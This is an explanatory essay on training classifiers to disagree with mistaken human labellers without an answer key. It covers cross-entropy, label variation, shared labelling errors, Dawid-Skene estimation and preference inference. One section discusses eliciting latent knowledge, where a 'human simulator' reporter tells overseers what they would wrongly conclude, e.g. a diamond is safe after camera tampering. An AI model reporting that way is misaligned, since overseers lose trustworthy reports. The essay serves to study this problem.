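# Training a model to disagree with its human labellers when there is no answer key

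## Human labels without an answer key

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as X-rays into "malignant" and "benign" or website comments into "harmful" and "harmless". Engineers seldom write the sorting rules by hand. They collect examples, ask people to assign each one a category (the label), and adjust the program until its outputs agree with the labels. This works well when the labels are right, but often some are wrong and nobody has a separate record of the right answers to check them against. The problem is to train a classifier that disagrees with its human labellers on exactly the items they got wrong.

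The adjusting runs on a single number. For each example the classifier gives every category a probability, and a loss function turns those probabilities and the label into a penalty. The usual penalty for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label:

loss = −log q(label)

Suppose a person labelled a comment harmful. If the classifier gave "harmful" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Over many passes, training changes the classifier's internal settings to lower the average penalty. Label-matching is training of this kind, which minimises the difference between a model's outputs and human labels. The penalty is calculated from the human label, whether or not that label is correct, so a classifier that gives the correct category a probability of 0.9 still receives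 a penalty of 2.3 when the labeller picked the other one.

A task with no answer key lacks ground truth, meaning the correct answer to each item, known independently of the training labels. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s for measurements taken on the ground rather than read from an image taken far above. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely, for any dataset they treat as holding the true values. Most such datasets are better described as a gold standard, a fallible source that people treat as ground truth for a limited purpose. For example, one popular dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous based on a field guide. Its compiler grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, and no record survives of which ones they were. A classifier that called one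 of them edible would be marked wrong even though it might be right. Högberg and colleagues also argue that every ground truth is a human construction. Their cases don't require that conclusion, because whether a mushroom makes people ill doesn't depend on someone's choice to drop the "unknown" category.

How far a classifier can be right when it disagrees with its labels depends on what makes an answer right. Sometimes a fact determines the answer, but nobody has access to it during training. In grammar, and more disputably in morals, correctness depends on human practice, but people can still get individual cases wrong. In matters of taste, people can differ without anyone being wrong.

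### Facts out of reach

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) is about software that judges suspicious regions in medical scans. Only a biopsy shows whether such a region is cancer, but biopsies are expensive and risky, so developers often train the software on the opinions of several radiologists instead.

A model corrects its teacher when its label is right and the teacher's is wrong, whether or not anyone ever finds out. For example, if radiologists call a region malignant, the classifier calls it benign, and a biopsy would have come back clean, the classifier was right. The difficulty is finding evidence that it was right. Raykar and colleagues point out that a majority vote gives the wrong answer when one true expert is outnumbered by novices who all make the same mistake. They add in a footnote that even a biopsy sometimes cannot confirm whether tissue is cancerous,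 so it is an excellent gold standard but not ground truth.

### Practices that people follow imperfectly

Grammar has no biopsy. What makes a sentence correct English is something about how English speakers use and judge the language, so it may seem that a classifier at odds with the speakers must be wrong. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, argued otherwise in *Learning Normativity* (2020). Speakers make typos, so common usage and correct usage come slightly apart. They recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and can often repair a sentence of their own on a second look. They know some of the rules, but those rules hold only in typical cases, and linguists are still working on the rest. What people write, what they accept and what the rulebooks prescribe all carry a great deal of information about correct usage, and it can differ from any of them. It is not, Demski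 writes, "(quite) just whatever humans judge it is". Nearly everyone learns it anyway, and some people end up better at it than their teachers. (Demski draws from this a list of requirements for a machine learner, among them the ability to revise what a piece of feedback meant.)

There is good evidence that learners can surpass their teachers. In *When learners surpass their models* (2004), Singleton and Newport studied Simon, a deaf child whose only source of American Sign Language (ASL) was his parents, who had both learned it after the age of 15. At seven he took a test of ASL morphology, the way signs are built from meaningful parts. *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) reports that his parents produced the parts of verbs of motion correctly about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. On most of these parts, he did as well as children whose parents were native signers.

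Simon's parents made inconsistent errors, so the correct form was also the most regular one he saw, and he could improve on them by favouring it. Newport describes laboratory experiments that isolate this habit. Learners heard a made-up language in which one small word, *ka*, followed nouns 67% of the time and another, *po*, 33% of the time, with nothing to predict which. Adults reproduced the 67/33 split, but children of five and six said *ka* about 90% of the time. Neither word was a mistake, so the children had made something close to a rule where none existed. The same habit therefore corrects a teacher's scattered errors but also removes real variation. If Simon's parents had almost always made the same mistake, he would presumably have kept it.

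A reviewer signing as Jérémy, with the approval of his colleagues Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected to Demski's example on other grounds. He argued that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers differ over how to handle facts, and what readers tolerate in fiction varies by genre and reader. Demski had suggested that people could recognise superhuman language by its immaculate spelling, more exciting prose and more compelling arguments. The reviewer accepted that the idea of superhuman grammar may make sense, but denied that lively writing is an extension of it. He would count a system as superhuman at language only if it outranked people at many tasks, each with its own norms.

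The objection defeats the idea of a single ideal of language, but not the narrower point that within one setting, such as the verbs Simon signed, teachers can fall short of a standard they help to sustain. Even within one setting, though, the standard does not settle every case. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), describes work on part-of-speech tagging, where annotators mark each word as a noun, verb and so on. Both experts and non-experts disagreed among themselves over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Some of the disagreements in tagging came from plain errors, but others were over linguistically debatable cases, and increasingly detailed guidelines did not remove them.

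Correcting a teacher in this situation therefore means something like giving the answer that competent participants, on a second look, would prefer to their first one for that setting. If they would not prefer any other answer, there is nothing to correct. People disagree about whether morality works this way. A moral realist would group moral questions with the biopsy, while someone who thinks moral judgements express attitudes may place them closer to taste.

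### Differences with nobody mistaken

Two people can disagree about whether a remark is offensive without either having slipped. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate this with the remark "You're being ridiculous." One annotator calls it offensive on both occasions of asking, the other calls it inoffensive on both, and each stands by the verdict on review. They write the label that annotator *i* believes correct for item *j* as

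μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the reading that the population shares and δ_ij is that annotator's own stable departure from it. If every δ is zero, there is one truth for everybody. Errors come on top, from hard items, from an annotator's standing tendencies and from passing lapses such as fatigue.

Without an answer key, a model can correct labellers only by their own standards, as when an annotator rereads an old label and rejects it. If the model overrides a sincere opinion, it just misreports that opinion. It can still learn what share of people would give each answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the usual term for these differences, "human label variation", and argued against treating them as noise. Uma and colleagues object that a single gold label for offensiveness puts one subjective reading above all the others.

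Simple methods are enough to model the spread of labels. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 training methods on 6 datasets, and two of the simplest did best in most cases. One treats each person's label as a separate training example, and the other trains with cross-entropy on the full split of labels instead of the majority's choice. One of their scores, soft accuracy, takes the smaller of the true and predicted shares in each category and adds these up for each item. If people split evenly between two categories and the model predicts 20/80, it scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

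A model that predicts the spread of its labellers' answers can still be right to disagree with them as a group, because they may be the wrong people to ask. Högberg and colleagues recall that the researchers who used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 warned that these people did not represent everyone the model would affect. For the radiologists, predicting the spread is not enough. If three in five say "malignant", a model that predicts exactly that split gets a perfect score on soft accuracy, whether or not the patient has cancer.

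Real datasets mix these situations, and the amount of disagreement does not show in what proportions. Uma and colleagues report disagreement on 64.3% of items in Phrase Detectives, a collection of texts in which people mark what pronouns and other phrases refer to. Ambiguity explained the disagreement on only 12.6% of those items. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a contrasting result from two datasets in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Over 30% of examples showed disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly avoids classifying variation as signal or noise in advance.

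Chew and colleagues propose a test for whether labellers disagree because there is one truth that is hard to see or because there are several truths. Four annotators labelled 500 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, and explained their labels in writing. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own. If people mostly have trouble with the same items, that suggests one truth, while differences that follow particular people and pairs of people suggest several. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several truths, but the figures support this only loosely. Variance between items (0.94) was about four times the variance between pairs (0.23). The largest component (1.16) was between judges, which may just reflect how strict each one was, and there were only four of them. Chew and colleagues also caution that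 stable camps could be specialists and novices. For anyone hoping to correct the labellers, this is the important caution, because a minority who know better can produce the same statistical pattern as a minority with different tastes.

### The moderation example

In an invented example, five people label 1,000 comments as harmful or harmless. On 900 ordinary comments, each person errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The remaining 100 are harmless sarcasm, which each person wrongly calls harmful 80% of the time. The sarcasm is harmless by stipulation, and nobody in the example has access to this ground truth.

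| | Ordinary comments | Harmless sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong labels expected from five people | 450 of 4,500 | 400 of 500 |
| Comments the majority of five gets wrong | about 8 | about 94 |
| Comments a majority of fifteen would get wrong | almost none | more than 99 |

The slips on ordinary comments are independent errors, meaning that one labeller's mistake does not make another labeller more likely to make the same one, so extra labellers outvote them. Misreading sarcasm is a shared error. Most labellers make it on the same kind of comment, so adding labellers makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote. The five labellers can share an error without conferring. Each has a 17% chance of mislabelling a comment drawn at random from the whole set. If one labeller gets it wrong, the chance that the next did too rises to 43%, because the comment is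 now much more likely to be sarcastic.

The usual ways of measuring labellers can hide this. In the part of their study that assumes a single correct answer, Chew and colleagues count every label that differs from the consensus as an error. For the sarcastic comments, this method would nearly always penalise the labellers who got the answer right.

The pattern of votes on a comment doesn't reveal the shared error either. A sarcastic comment gets four votes for "harmful" and one for "harmless" 41% of the time, and an ordinary comment that is truly harmful gets the same split 33% of the time, when one labeller makes a mistake. A community in which four people in five sincerely find sarcasm harmful, with nobody mistaken, would also label those 100 comments the same way. Sarcasm can be detected from the text of the comments, but a learner that detects it and is trained to match the labels will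 learn to call it harmful.

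## Working out what label-matching will teach

Label-matching teaches a classifier how likely people are to give each label. This follows from the penalty, by a short calculation.

Take one comment, and suppose that a fraction p of the people who might label it would call it harmful. The classifier gives "harmful" a probability of q, so its penalty is −log q when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − q) when it is "harmless". On average, the penalty is

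L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The lowest point of this curve is where its slope is zero:

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0

Solving for q gives q = p. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so it has no other minimum. With more than two categories, the expected penalty splits into two sums over the categories k:

L(q) = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The first sum depends only on how much people disagree, so no classifier can change it. The second is never negative and is zero only when every q_k equals p_k, so the best classifier by this measure is the one that predicts the labellers exactly.

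For a harmless sarcastic comment in the moderation example, p is 0.8, so the best classifier by this measure favours the wrong answer. A classifier that gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.50, compared with 1.86 for one that rightly gives it a probability of only 0.1.

The result holds for a learner with enough data and enough capacity. Real training lowers the average penalty on a finite set of labels. When each comment has only one label, a large network can bring that average close to zero by memorising the labels, including the labellers' mistakes. Developers guard against this by testing the classifier on labels they kept out of training. A classifier with too little capacity may be unable to distinguish two kinds of comment, in which case its best output for both is their average label probability, not the p for each.

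### What the moderation classifier learns

In the moderation example, an ideal learner matches every label probability and reports whichever label is likelier. It therefore labels every ordinary comment correctly and every sarcastic comment "harmful".

| | One labeller | Ideal label-matching learner | A learner that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 ordinary comments | 90% | 100% | 100% |
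| Correct on the 100 sarcastic comments | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct overall | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with a new labeller | 81% | 89% | 83% |

The learner is seven percentage points more accurate than its labellers overall but less accurate than any of them on sarcasm, because it always reports the likelier label. If it instead drew its answers at random in proportion to its probabilities, it would be right 83% of the time, the same as a labeller. The adults in Newport's experiments likewise reproduced the split they had heard. Choosing the likelier of two labels reduces any error rate below one half to zero and raises any error rate above one half to 100%, so it removes the labellers' independent errors but makes the learner repeat their shared error on sarcasm every time.

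The last row of the table is the most worrying for a developer. Without ground truth, the obvious way to compare two classifiers is to measure how often each agrees with labels that neither was trained on. The classifier that misjudges all the sarcasm scores 89% on that test and the perfect one scores 83%, so the developer would discard the perfect one.

### When an imitator beats its teachers

A model can become much more accurate than its training labels if the labelling errors are random, because the correct label is still more common than any one wrong label. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested this in *Who Said What* (2018) using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They replaced some of the training labels with a randomly chosen wrong digit, trained a small neural network on them, and measured its errors on correctly labelled test images.

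| Training labels replaced with a wrong digit | Network's error on the test images |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

A network trained to identify digits in images, using labels that were wrong 80% of the time, made errors on only about one image in twelve. Each label was corrupted only once, before training began, so the network could not average several labels of the same image and had to pool the labels of similar images instead. Among similar images, the correct digit still received 20% of the labels, while each of the nine wrong digits received about 9%, so the output that best matched the labels still ranked the correct digit first. When the labels were made even less reliable, the network's error rate eventually rose catastrophically.

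An appendix to the longer version, *Who Said What* (2017), estimates how much information the noise removes, using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A clean label for one of ten equally common digits carries log 10, or about 2.3 units. A label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044. By this estimate, 60,000 noisy labels carry as much information as 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,148, clean ones. In practice, the researchers needed about 1,000 clean labels to get similar results.

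Labellers in the moderation example are also wrong 80% of the time on sarcasm, but there every wrong label is "harmful", so the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. Guan and colleagues claim only that a network can outdo its teacher when the teacher's errors are random. Their networks were small and the task was easy, but a larger network would face the same limit, because it comes from how many labels fall in each category.

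When labelling errors follow a pattern, a model trained on the labels learns the pattern. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained an image classifier until it was right on 63.1% of test photographs in ten categories. He used it to label 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mistakes was right on 49.7% of the test photographs, which is below the first classifier's accuracy but well above the 10% or so expected from guessing. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels leaked information about the classifier that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues, whose paper he was discussing, suggested in reply that a moderately accurate classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A network trained on that label learns the association, which is often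 useful, along with the mistake about horses.

Cunningham's essay *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists further ways in which a model that imitates people can outperform them. The first is by averaging out noise. The average of several judgments has a smaller error than the individual judgments have on average but, as with votes, averaging doesn't remove any error they share.

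People also know different things. Cunningham points out that if a paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals', a classifier trained on both could outperform either radiologist across the whole set. This works only when the people who label a topic are the ones who understand it. A language model trained on public writing will answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

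Guan and colleagues found a similar gain with real experts, doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. The doctors agreed with one another only 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time. A network that learned the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.83%. The error fell to 21.86% when the researchers gave the network a separate output for each of 30 doctors, plus one for all the rest, and averaged these outputs. Learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.58%. To set the weights, the researchers combined the predicted opinions of doctors who had not graded an image, and adjusted the weights to better match the opinions of those who had. A modelled doctor therefore gained weight by helping to predict colleagues' grades, so this method would not have corrected an error common to the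 whole profession. The test could also have missed such an error, because its reference grades came from three retina specialists who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

Cunningham's argument about tacit knowledge is that people can often judge better than they can explain or produce. He cites work in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that nobody had clearly asked the human writers to aim at what the raters were scoring. If the comparison is fair, the model writes better summaries than people do, but it still depends on their judgement. A moderation label is already a judgement, so a classifier that only reproduces such labels has much less room to improve on people.

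The remaining mechanisms on his list are interpolation, where a model combines different people's answers to reach one that none of them had, and better prior assumptions. To illustrate the second, he imagines a language model trained on records of astronomical observations that picks up cycles no astronomer has noticed. It might give the astronomers' answer when asked where Venus will be, but a better one when asked to continue a record of where observers saw Venus. Those records depend on the planets as well as the astronomers' beliefs, whereas the labels on the sarcastic comments record only what people thought. Cunningham, writing in 2023 with an update in 2024, called the evidence for superhuman performance through imitation unclear, partly because many benchmarks use human labels as the right answers.

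A learner may also fail to copy some of the labellers' mistakes because it has too little capacity. Suppose half of the 900 ordinary comments are truly harmful, and a small classifier cannot tell sarcasm from ordinary harmless comments. It treats the two kinds as one group of 550, of which people call (450 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.8)/550, or 23%, harmful. The classifier therefore calls the whole group harmless and gets all 1,000 comments right. If it confuses sarcasm with ordinary harmful comments instead, people call 88% of the combined group harmful, and the classifier repeats their mistake about sarcasm. The developer cannot tell from the labels which confusion would correct the mistake. Even where one does, a bigger classifier that learns to recognise sarcasm would go back to making it.

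For some tasks, human judgement defines the right answer, so a model cannot improve on it. Cunningham's examples include content moderation, where the right answer is typically either the majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgement of a senior employee. If the majority vote defines harm, most raters cannot share an error, because whatever they call harmful is harmful. If the senior employee's judgement defines it, most raters can be wrong, and a model that copies them will be wrong too.

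### Answering the question or predicting the answer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described the problem as a choice between two models that training might produce, one that answers the question and one that predicts what a human would answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the choice with an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the building's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its developers add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on answers from people who have watched the video.

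The hoped-for reporter is a direct translator, which puts what the model has worked out about the room into human terms. The worry is that training will instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the same video. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so skilfully that no viewer could tell, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

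When people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and receive the same penalty, so it is unclear which of them training would find. A mistaken label makes training favour the human simulator, which, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "correctly copies the mistake", while the direct translator is penalised for giving the true answer.

In the moderation example, random slips at a constant rate give the simulator no advantage, because a translator that allows for a 10% chance of a slip predicts the labels on ordinary comments exactly as well. The simulator does better on sarcasm. It gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8, for an expected penalty of 0.50, while a translator that gave the true answer and allowed for a 20% chance of a slip would give "harmful" 0.2, for an expected penalty of 1.33. Over all 1,000 comments, the average penalty is 0.34 for the simulator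 and 0.43 for the translator. To match the simulator, the translator would have to include a description of how people misread sarcasm, and keep its own verdict separate from its prediction of the labellers' verdict.

Christiano and colleagues regard mistaken labels as the lesser obstacle, because training could produce the wrong reporter even with perfect data. If training already favoured the direct translator, they argue, it could tolerate a small amount of error. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. The moderation labels are systematically wrong on a tenth of the comments, far above any such rate. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative. The translator would then avoid a penalty wherever labellers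 hesitate, but labellers who confidently mistake sarcasm for abuse would still penalise the correct answer.

### Wants and mistakes

A related problem arises when an observer tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She may have wanted a doughnut all along, or she may have wanted the café and lacked self-control. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions on its own.

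They describe a person by two components. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and lapses. If π is the behaviour, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's behaviour π perfectly and has to recover her planner p and reward function R. But for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Three extreme pairs of planner and reward function all fit the same behaviour. The person may want nothing at all and act by rote. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she wants least, and want the reverse of everything she does. More generally, reversing both the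 planner and the reward function in any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged.

An assistant that acts on the wrong pair can incur a large loss. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's point that a description of what is the case doesn't imply what ought to be without a further premise.

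Researchers do infer preferences from flawed behaviour, but they supply the premise themselves. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier draft, discusses a successful attempt by Evans and colleagues to do this with simulated people walking among cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. The method considered only six planners, which differed in whether a nearby doughnut shop could divert them, whether they foresaw this, and whether they knew which restaurants were open. None of the six was anti-rational. Because the list was so short, the observer could learn a good deal about the preferences from the behaviour.

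### Truth and error patterns

The same construction works for labels. Let t be the true category of comment x. The probability of each label is then

P(label | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) · P(label | t, x)

A model trained to match labels learns the left-hand side. On the right, the first factor is the truth about the comment, and the second is the labellers' error pattern, which is how they respond to a comment of that kind when t is the right answer. If the error pattern can be anything, any account of the truth will fit the labels, because we can always suppose that people would have given the same labels whatever the truth was. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Here, enough labels identify the left-hand side but not the two factors on the right.

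Four accounts of the moderation labels show the range. The last column keeps the supposition that half of the ordinary comments are truly harmful.

| Truth about ordinary comments | Truth about sarcasm | Labellers' error rates | Labellers right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the majority says | Harmless | 10% on ordinary comments, 80% on sarcasm | 83% |
| As the majority says | Harmful | 10% on ordinary comments, 20% on sarcasm | 89% |
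| The opposite of what the majority says | Harmful | 90% on ordinary comments, 20% on sarcasm | 17% |
| All harmless | Harmless | 90% on comments the majority calls harmful, 10% on other ordinary comments, 80% on sarcasm | 47% |

All four accounts in the table predict the same labels, including how often five people split four to one, so collecting several labels for each comment can't distinguish them. Doing so can rule out some other accounts. For example, if 80 of 100 sarcastic comments were harmful, the other 20 were harmless and the labellers never erred, 80% of the labels would still be "harmful", but every vote would be unanimous.

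Most people would dismiss the last two rows at once, on the ground that labellers are not that bad. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about labellers and the labels themselves do not support it. It also has to be worded carefully. If labellers are right more often than not over the whole set, the first two rows both survive. If they are right more often than not on every kind of comment, only the second row survives, and in the example the second row is false. (Methods that estimate each labeller's error rate need assumptions of this sort too.)

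### Whether simplicity can decide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually pick the simplest, and a learner might choose between truth and error patterns the same way. Preferring simplicity helps when the errors are irregular, because the correct pattern can be described with a short rule, while scattered errors need a long list. This is how Simon improved on his parents' inconsistent signing.

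A preference for shorter explanations helps much less when labellers share an error, because the error is regular too. The first account defines harm plainly, perhaps as "meant to hurt somebody", and puts an exception in the error pattern because people misread sarcasm. The second puts the exception in the definition of harm, which becomes "meant to hurt somebody, or sarcastic". Neither is obviously shorter. The first may be shorter if the learner already has a compact way to represent the intention to hurt. If the learner defines harm by the words in a comment, the second may need no exception for sarcasm. A model that only has to predict labels can be shorter than either, because it can store the label probabilities without separating truth from error.

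Mindermann and Armstrong argue that simplicity, measured as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, is generally not enough to pick out the realistic planner and reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be run to generate it. A few more instructions then turn that behaviour into an extreme pair, such as a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. The extreme pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. A realistic pair, however, must include a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce that difference. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof,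 that the realistic pair is probably longer than the extreme ones.

One objection to the conjecture is that the realistic pair, though complicated, may still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if wants and biases really do generate it, the shortest program for it may already contain them. The extreme pairs would then be slightly longer than the realistic one, because they are built on top of it. I find this objection persuasive, but it does not rule out the reversed pair, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few instructions.

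Strictly, a hypothesis loses on simplicity if it is even a few instructions longer. One could also add two cancelling negations to any theory in physics, and nobody thinks that this discredits simplicity there. But a physicist who picks the padded theory still predicts every observation correctly, while an assistant that picks the reversed preferences will work against the person it is meant to help. Only a few instructions decide which preferences it picks, and that difference depends on the programming language used to measure length. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest program of all.

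Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the human simulator may be the simpler model even if no labels are mistaken. They use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In their version, people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they speak of objects that sit still, flicker or move. A direct translator has to store the exact arrangement of cells behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the shorter program and, by a similar argument, the faster one. Because the case is constructed, it shows that favouring simplicity can lead to the wrong model, but not how often it would.

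### What a correcting objective has to add

A second community could have the same comments and labels as the moderation example, but with sarcasm that does real harm and is missed by one labeller in five. A training method that uses only the comments and labels would produce the same classifier for both communities, and that classifier would be wrong about sarcasm in one of them. This is true of every such method, including any that developers might invent to replace cross-entropy. A method can be right about the first community only if it relies on an assumption that rules out the second, or uses evidence that differs between them.

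Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind "normative assumptions" when they concern people's wants and rationality. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses, and often agree, and infer that people must already share such assumptions. For labels, the assumption might concern how labellers err, or which concepts a well-trained model is likely to have learned elsewhere. The evidence might be a biopsy, or a labeller's second look at a comment. Even a little evidence can help a lot. If the two communities were the only possibilities, one reliable verdict on one sarcastic comment would be enough to tell them apart.

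## Inferring the true label from a model of the labellers

One way to supply the missing assumption is to describe how labellers make mistakes. This approach comes from medical statistics, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patients' records when nobody knows the patients' true responses. They treated the true response as a hidden quantity and each observer's entry as a noisy report of it. An observer whose entries usually agree with everyone else's is probably reliable. Giving that observer more weight improves the estimate of the true responses, which in turn improves the estimate of who is reliable.

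### The Dawid-Skene model

The model gives each labeller j a confusion matrix θ_j, with one row for each true category and one column for each label. The entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that labeller j gives the label l to an item whose true category is k. For example, a moderator who recognises 95% of harmful comments and 80% of harmless ones has the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.80). If π_k is the share of items in category k, and l_ij is the label that j gave to item i, the probability of all the labels on that item is

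P(labels on item i) = Σ_k π_k Π_j θ_j(k, l_ij)

Multiplying over the labellers assumes that their errors are independent once the true category is fixed, which is called conditional independence. The matrix also has no term for the item, so the model treats every harmless comment as equally easy to misread. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all items, and the best-fitting π and θ are the values that maximize it.

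If we knew the true categories, we could count each labeller's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the categories. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Choose a starting value for μ_i(k), the probability that item i belongs to category k. The share of labellers who chose k will do.
2. In the maximisation step, treat these probabilities as fractional counts. The new π_k is the average of μ_i(k) over all items. The new θ_j(k, l) is the sum of μ_i(k) over the items that j labelled l, divided by the sum over all the items that j labelled.
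3. In the expectation step, use the new rates to revise the probabilities. Each μ_i(k) becomes proportional to π_k Π_j θ_j(k, l_ij), scaled so that the values for each item add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the estimates can settle at a local maximum. Raykar and colleagues therefore suggest running the procedure from several starting points.

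With two categories, the result is a weighted vote. Raykar and colleagues show that each labeller's weight is logit(sensitivity) + logit(specificity), where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). Sensitivity is the share of positive cases the labeller marks positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases the labeller marks negative. A labeller who is right 95% of the time in both categories has a weight of 5.9, compared with 0.8 for one who is right 60% of the time in both. If the categories are equally common, one labeller of the first kind outvotes seven of the second, so the method can overrule a large majority.

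### Training the classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's method estimates the labels of items that people have already labelled. To get a classifier for new items, a developer could train one on the estimated labels afterwards, but Raykar and colleagues do both at once. They replace the fixed share π_k with the classifier's own probability for each item, p_i. The expectation step then combines the classifier's opinion with the votes:

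μ_i = a_i p_i / (a_i p_i + b_i (1 − p_i))

Here a_i is the probability of the votes on item i if it is positive, and b_i is their probability if it is negative. The maximisation step re-estimates each labeller's error rates and retrains the classifier to match μ_i instead of the human labels. Any classifier that accepts probabilities as labels will work. For one that doesn't, the developer can replace an item whose μ_i is 0.8 with ten copies, eight labelled positive and two labelled negative.

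Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, for which they had biopsy results. They simulated two expert radiologists, who caught 90% and 80% of the cancers, and three novices, who caught 55–60%. They scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign region. Training on the majority vote gave an AUC of 0.882. The joint method gave 0.913, almost the same as training on the biopsy results (0.915). In another run, estimating the labels first and then training on them gave 0.884, compared with 0.905 for the joint method.

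The simulated radiologists made mistakes exactly as the model assumes, so this experiment tests whether the method works when its assumptions hold. A second experiment used real opinions from four radiologists on 75 lesions in breast MRI scans. The joint classifier scored 0.879 and the majority-vote classifier 0.828, but the estimated labels were hardly better than the majority vote (0.944 against 0.937).

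Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, replaced EM with ordinary neural-network training. Their network outputs a probability for each possible true category and multiplies these probabilities by a labeller's confusion matrix to predict that labeller's answer. Training adjusts the network and all the matrices together to reduce the cross-entropy between the predictions and the labellers' actual answers.

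Cross-entropy alone doesn't determine the matrices. Suppose a labeller calls a fifth of cats "dog" and a fifth of dogs "cat". The network could give each animal's true class a probability of 100%, with the labeller's matrix accounting for the errors, or it could give the true class 80%, with a matrix that represents a perfect labeller. Both predict the labels equally well. Tanno and colleagues therefore add the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, to the loss that training minimizes. The trace is 1.6 for the confused labeller and 2 for the perfect one, so the first solution has the lower loss. In general, the added term pushes the estimates towards the least reliable labellers who could still have produced the labels.

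They proved that this recovers the true matrices if errors don't depend on the image and labellers are, on average, more likely to give each label to an image of that category than to an image of any other category. They then simulated four labellers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One sometimes guessed at random, one mixed up similar things such as cats and dogs, one confused neighbouring categories, and one had the wrong names for the categories. On average, their labels were right 45% of the time.

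| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | All four labels for each image | One label for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (on the majority vote where there are four labels) | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| A confusion matrix for each labeller | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| The same, with the trace penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

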